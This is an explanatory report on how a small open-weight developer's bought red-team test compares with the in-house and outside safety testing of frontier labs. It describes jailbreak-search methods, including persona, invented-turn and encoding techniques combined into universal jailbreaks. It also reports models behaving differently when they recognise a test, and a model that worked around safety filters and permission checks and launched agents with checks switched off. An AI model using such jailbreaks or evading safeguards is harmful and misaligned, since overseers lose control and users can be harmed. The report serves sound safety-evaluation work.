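Writing up the records might take a consultant an extra day, which would cost about $2,080 at the rate in the earlier budget. Some sellers will refuse to let anyone publish their reports or will want to keep their attack prompts secret. The company can still use such a test to find flaws, but it should at least ask for the records and a written description of the method. If a seller won't provide those, the company would do better to spend the money on another tester.

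## How does bought testing compare with a frontier developer's own?

A bought test covers much less than a frontier developer's own programme and usually comes near the end of development. But a small developer can give an outside tester better access than most frontier companies do. Frontier programmes vary, and some have produced models that took few resources to break.

### What Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5.1

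On 1 September 2026 Anthropic published test results for two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and hacking. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is only for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) runs to more than 200 pages and covers catastrophic risks, hacking, harmful requests, AI agents, alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends), the model's welfare and general capabilities.

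Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. It had snapshots of the model from various points in training and a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. Outside evaluators tested versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. Anthropic used their results in deciding whether to launch.

METR's part was to judge how much the model could contribute to AI research. It had ten business days of API access and could read the model's reasoning (METR, 2026). Anthropic also gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a staff member. METR relied mainly on this information and its knowledge of earlier models, and ran only a few tests of its own.

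METR's ten business days are about as long as the eleven consultant days in the $25,000 budget described earlier, although METR may have had several people working. The bigger difference is that METR examined one risk while other teams, mostly at Anthropic, examined the rest.

Anthropic then repeated the process for Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out on 9 November. METR (2026) recorded its observations on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release. The ten-person company in the earlier example has only six weeks in total. Early testing leaves time to fix problems, but the model may change afterwards. In a later report, METR calls the snapshot it tested "Model 3 Early", so the released version may have behaved somewhat differently.

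Anthropic also uses far more specialists than a small developer could afford. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of a trial in which 16 people used Mythos 5.2 on a problem about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another 16 used it on a problem about rare earths. Of the 32, 27 thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. If everyone worked for the full 16 hours, the trial took 64 eight-hour days, not counting grading. The largest of the three budgets for a small developer included forty days of consultants' time and a narrow expert panel.

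In the trial, graders estimated that participants would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without the model, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model didn't reach the higher of Anthropic's two danger thresholds for biology, but complains that outsiders can't tell what score would have reached it. A small developer can easily do better on this point by writing down its threshold before the test.

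### How OpenAI searches for jailbreaks

Before and during the preview of GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. At the $3 an hour assumed earlier, that would cost about $2.1 million, or 84 times the whole $25,000 budget. The actual cost may be lower, because OpenAI counted in units of an older chip that may be cheaper to rent.

When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, tries to fix the weakness and tests again. For its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that they no longer worked. It also tested the model on difficult requests from real use of its products, according to OpenAI's summary. A developer that has never hosted a model has no such requests.

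Outsiders also test frontier developers' models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on alignment tests by Apollo Research and the UK's AISI. For its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI switched off both models' cyber safeguards and tested the models on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it. AISI published the result on 1 December, two weeks after OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), so the card's first readers couldn't compare the two.

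### What happens after a bad result

Frontier developers change their models in response to test results. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model Sol had become less resistant to jailbreaks, so it adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, welcomes OpenAI's plain report but describes the problem as only partly fixed.

Frontier companies can also fix problems without changing a model's weights. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent models had. The safety instructions that Anthropic adds to conversations on its own website improved the results. Anthropic also gave Fable 5.1's filters a wider safety margin because the model had become better at hacking, so they still block some harmless requests.

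A small developer that gets the same bad result has fewer options. People who download the weights can skip any filter, so the developer has to retrain the model, withhold it, or publish it with the flaw. Retraining takes longer than adding a filter, so the developer needs the result earlier than a frontier company would, but it will often get the result later.

### The two programmes side by side

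The table compares the ten-person company's $25,000 package with Anthropic's and OpenAI's own testing. The package consists of free tools, two automated assessments and eleven days with a consultant. The company could spend five of those days on testing a copy of its model with the refusals removed.

| | Anthropic and OpenAI | Ten-person company with $25,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Full access for staff; often only an API for outsiders | Full weights for any tester able to use them |
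| Training checkpoints | Snapshots saved during training | Only those the company saves itself |
| Time | In-house work throughout development, plus outside tests such as METR's ten days | Eleven consultant days within six weeks |
| Hazard expertise | Specialist staff, expert trials and government testers | One security consultant |
| Test and repair | Repeated cycles, with old jailbreaks rerun on new models | One round of retraining and one retest |
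| Worst-case testing | Tests of versions without safeguards | Up to five days, if the contract includes it |
| Monitoring after release | Continuous on the company's own services | None for downloaded copies |

Some open-weight developers get more help than this. Thinking Machines had four outside organisations test Inkling before release, each for a different kind of risk. That is closer to a frontier developer's testing programme than anything the ten-person company could buy, but Inkling is more than 100 times the size of that company's model and attracts much more interest from evaluators.

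The company also doesn't need to match a frontier developer in every row. An eight-billion-parameter chat model is very unlikely to automate AI research, so a METR-style test of that risk would be a waste of money. The most important gaps are in expertise on whichever hazardous subjects the model is competent in, and in the chance to test again after a repair.

### Where a small developer can do better

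Most outside assessments of frontier systems rely on publicly available information and products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. When companies grant more access, they usually do so under individual contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and they strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

A small developer that is about to publish its weights can give the tester the file. The tester can then remove the model's refusals, study its internals and send it as many prompts as the budget allows, without the developer watching. Frontier companies can offer some of this access by preparing special versions of their models, as Anthropic does, but outside testers can use only the versions the company provides.

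Anthropic's own testing shows what access to a model's internals makes possible. AI models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which could make them behave better than in ordinary use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal signals reviews transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that the signals connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made.

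Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43 per cent of the transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic had full access to the model but gave little indication of how the property being scored changed the model's behaviour, and cheema argues that readers therefore can't tell how far to discount the results. An outsider with only an API couldn't have made the measurement.

With the weights, a small developer's tester could retrain the model or examine its internals, but most security consultants wouldn't know how. Many commercial platforms need only an address to send prompts to, so a developer gains nothing by giving them the weights. Access to the weights helps only if the developer hires someone with one of these skills. For a small chat model, retraining is probably the more useful skill, because a weaker model is less likely to notice that it is being tested.

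A small developer can also offer better terms for publication. METR drafted the summaries of its tests of Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, and Anthropic could review and edit them before METR approved the final text. Nobody paid METR for the work, and there is no sign that Anthropic removed anything important, but readers have more reason to trust a report if the contract lets the developer correct errors but not change the findings.

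A third advantage is that the published file stays the same. Hosted systems change constantly, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks. A tester of an open-weight model can record the file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Anyone who downloads the model can recompute the hash to confirm that they have the version the tester examined. Users of a hosted chatbot can't do this. The test results can still become outdated when attackers invent new jailbreaks, and they don't apply to altered copies.

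### What one late test can't replace

A test of the finished model may find a flaw without showing which part of the training caused it. In the earlier example, the company's training cut the refusal rate for harmful requests from 92 to 71 per cent. If the company trained the model in four stages and saved a copy after each one, it can test every copy. If the copies refuse 91, 90, 73 and 71 per cent of the requests, the third stage caused most of the drop. The company can then go back to the second copy and repeat the later stages with better data, instead of starting again.

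Saving the copies costs almost nothing. At two bytes per parameter, a copy of an eight-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes, so all four fit on an ordinary laptop. The company can run a free benchmark on each copy itself and give them all to the outside tester later. This is probably the cheapest way to get some of the benefit of testing throughout training.

Other benefits of in-house testing are harder to copy. Anthropic also reviewed its training data and looked for places where the model had cheated or lied during training. A consultant who arrives two weeks before release would struggle to do that, even with all the records.

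The $25,000 budget also pays for only one repair. If retraining stops the old attacks but creates new weaknesses, the company may have no money left to find them. It can reduce this risk by saving every successful attack and rerunning them all on each new version, as OpenAI does. It should keep some attacks out of the training data, because otherwise the model may learn to refuse those particular prompts and little else.

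Rare failures are even harder to catch before release. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found that the model sometimes worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, or launched other agents with their permission checks switched off. This happened in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses. A tester who reads 1,000 responses has less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in every 10,000. To have a 95 per cent chance, the tester would need to read about 30,000 responses, and would also have to recognise the fault.

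A company with many users can find such problems by monitoring their use of its models, but a small developer with no hosted service has to rely on reports from outsiders.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes protections throughout a model's life, from isolated environments during research to monitoring after release. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they hear about it, but researchers don't have a safe and reliable way to tell them. A small developer should at least publish an address for such reports, because they will help with its next model.

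### Frontier safeguards vary widely

All this effort doesn't guarantee a good result. In July 2026 FAR.AI, the nonprofit whose comparison of random and expert attacks was described earlier, tested the safeguards of four leading models under the same conditions. It built its attacks from 67 basic techniques, such as giving the model a persona, inventing earlier turns of a conversation or encoding the request. FAR.AI sampled 1,000 of the more than 100 million possible combinations at random and chose another 500 with guidance from experts.

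The *AI Security Leaderboard* counts a combination as a universal jailbreak if it works on more than 75 per cent of harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. The cost is FAR.AI's estimate of what an attacker using its tools would spend to find such a jailbreak by random search.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-guided combinations | Estimated cost of finding one |
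|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The companies behind Grok and Gemini have far more money and staff than any small developer, so a lack of resources doesn't explain their results. Grok also didn't improve on every test between versions. Expert-guided attacks found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but random search found more universal jailbreaks overall in Grok 4.5.

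The two models at the bottom of the table may still be unsafe. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the share that work is probably below 0.3 per cent. Out of 100 million combinations, that could still be up to 300,000. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, and acknowledges in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that a skilled attacker could probably find many more successful attacks.

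A small developer shouldn't expect its published model to match Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol on such a test, however much testing it buys, because people who download the weights can run the model without the filters and reasoning monitors that FAR.AI recommends.

A small developer can still copy the method. Twenty publicly known techniques make 190 pairs. Trying each pair on 50 harmful requests takes 9,500 prompts, which a free tool such as PyRIT can easily run on one rented graphics processor. The developer would then count how many pairs work on more than 75 per cent of the requests.

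The company should do this before the consultant arrives. On Grok and Gemini, FAR.AI's expert-guided attacks did best in the areas where random ones had already done well (a correlation of 0.93). If random pairs often get malware out of the company's model but never get a recipe for explosives, the consultant should probably spend most of the time on malware. The evidence comes from only two models, so reserving a day for the areas that looked safe would still be sensible.

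### Where a bought test falls on the assurance scale

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The scale is useful, even though many of the paper's contributors work for evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would benefit if companies bought more audits.

At AAL-1, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. The paper describes this as the best current practice and recommends it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. At AAL-2, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the company as a whole. The paper recommends this as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived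 them about anything important.

METR's work with Anthropic shows why the level matters. Its test of Mythos 5.2 in September used an API and some information from the company, which is roughly what AAL-1 describes. For its broader view of how far AI has taken over Anthropic's research, METR now refers readers to a later assessment based on much more internal information. According to Mowshowitz, that assessment estimated that AI was speeding up the research by a factor of about 1.9, which would have been very hard to work out by testing the model alone.

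A typical bought test falls below AAL-1. A full audit would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms such as addiction, and check the company's claims and practices in each area. A consultant who spends a week on jailbreaks covers part of the misuse area. The tester may also lack the independence the paper calls for, because the developer chose the firm and could have looked for a lenient one.

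Under the contract terms suggested earlier, a test could provide something close to AAL-1 assurance on one narrow question, such as how often the model helps with malware. The tester would have the actual model file, a version without refusals and a complete record of the attempts, so on that question the tester would rely less on the developer's word than METR did on Anthropic's.

Some parts of a deeper audit would also be unusually cheap at a ten-person company. A tester could interview everyone who worked on the model and read the training records in perhaps two days, for about $4,160 at the consultant's rate used earlier. Protecting the weights from theft, a major concern at a frontier company, no longer matters once the weights are public. The company would still need a tester who knows what to ask about training, which rules out many of the firms that sell red teaming. Those two days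 would also replace two days of attacks, which are probably worth more for a model that nobody has yet tried to break by hand.
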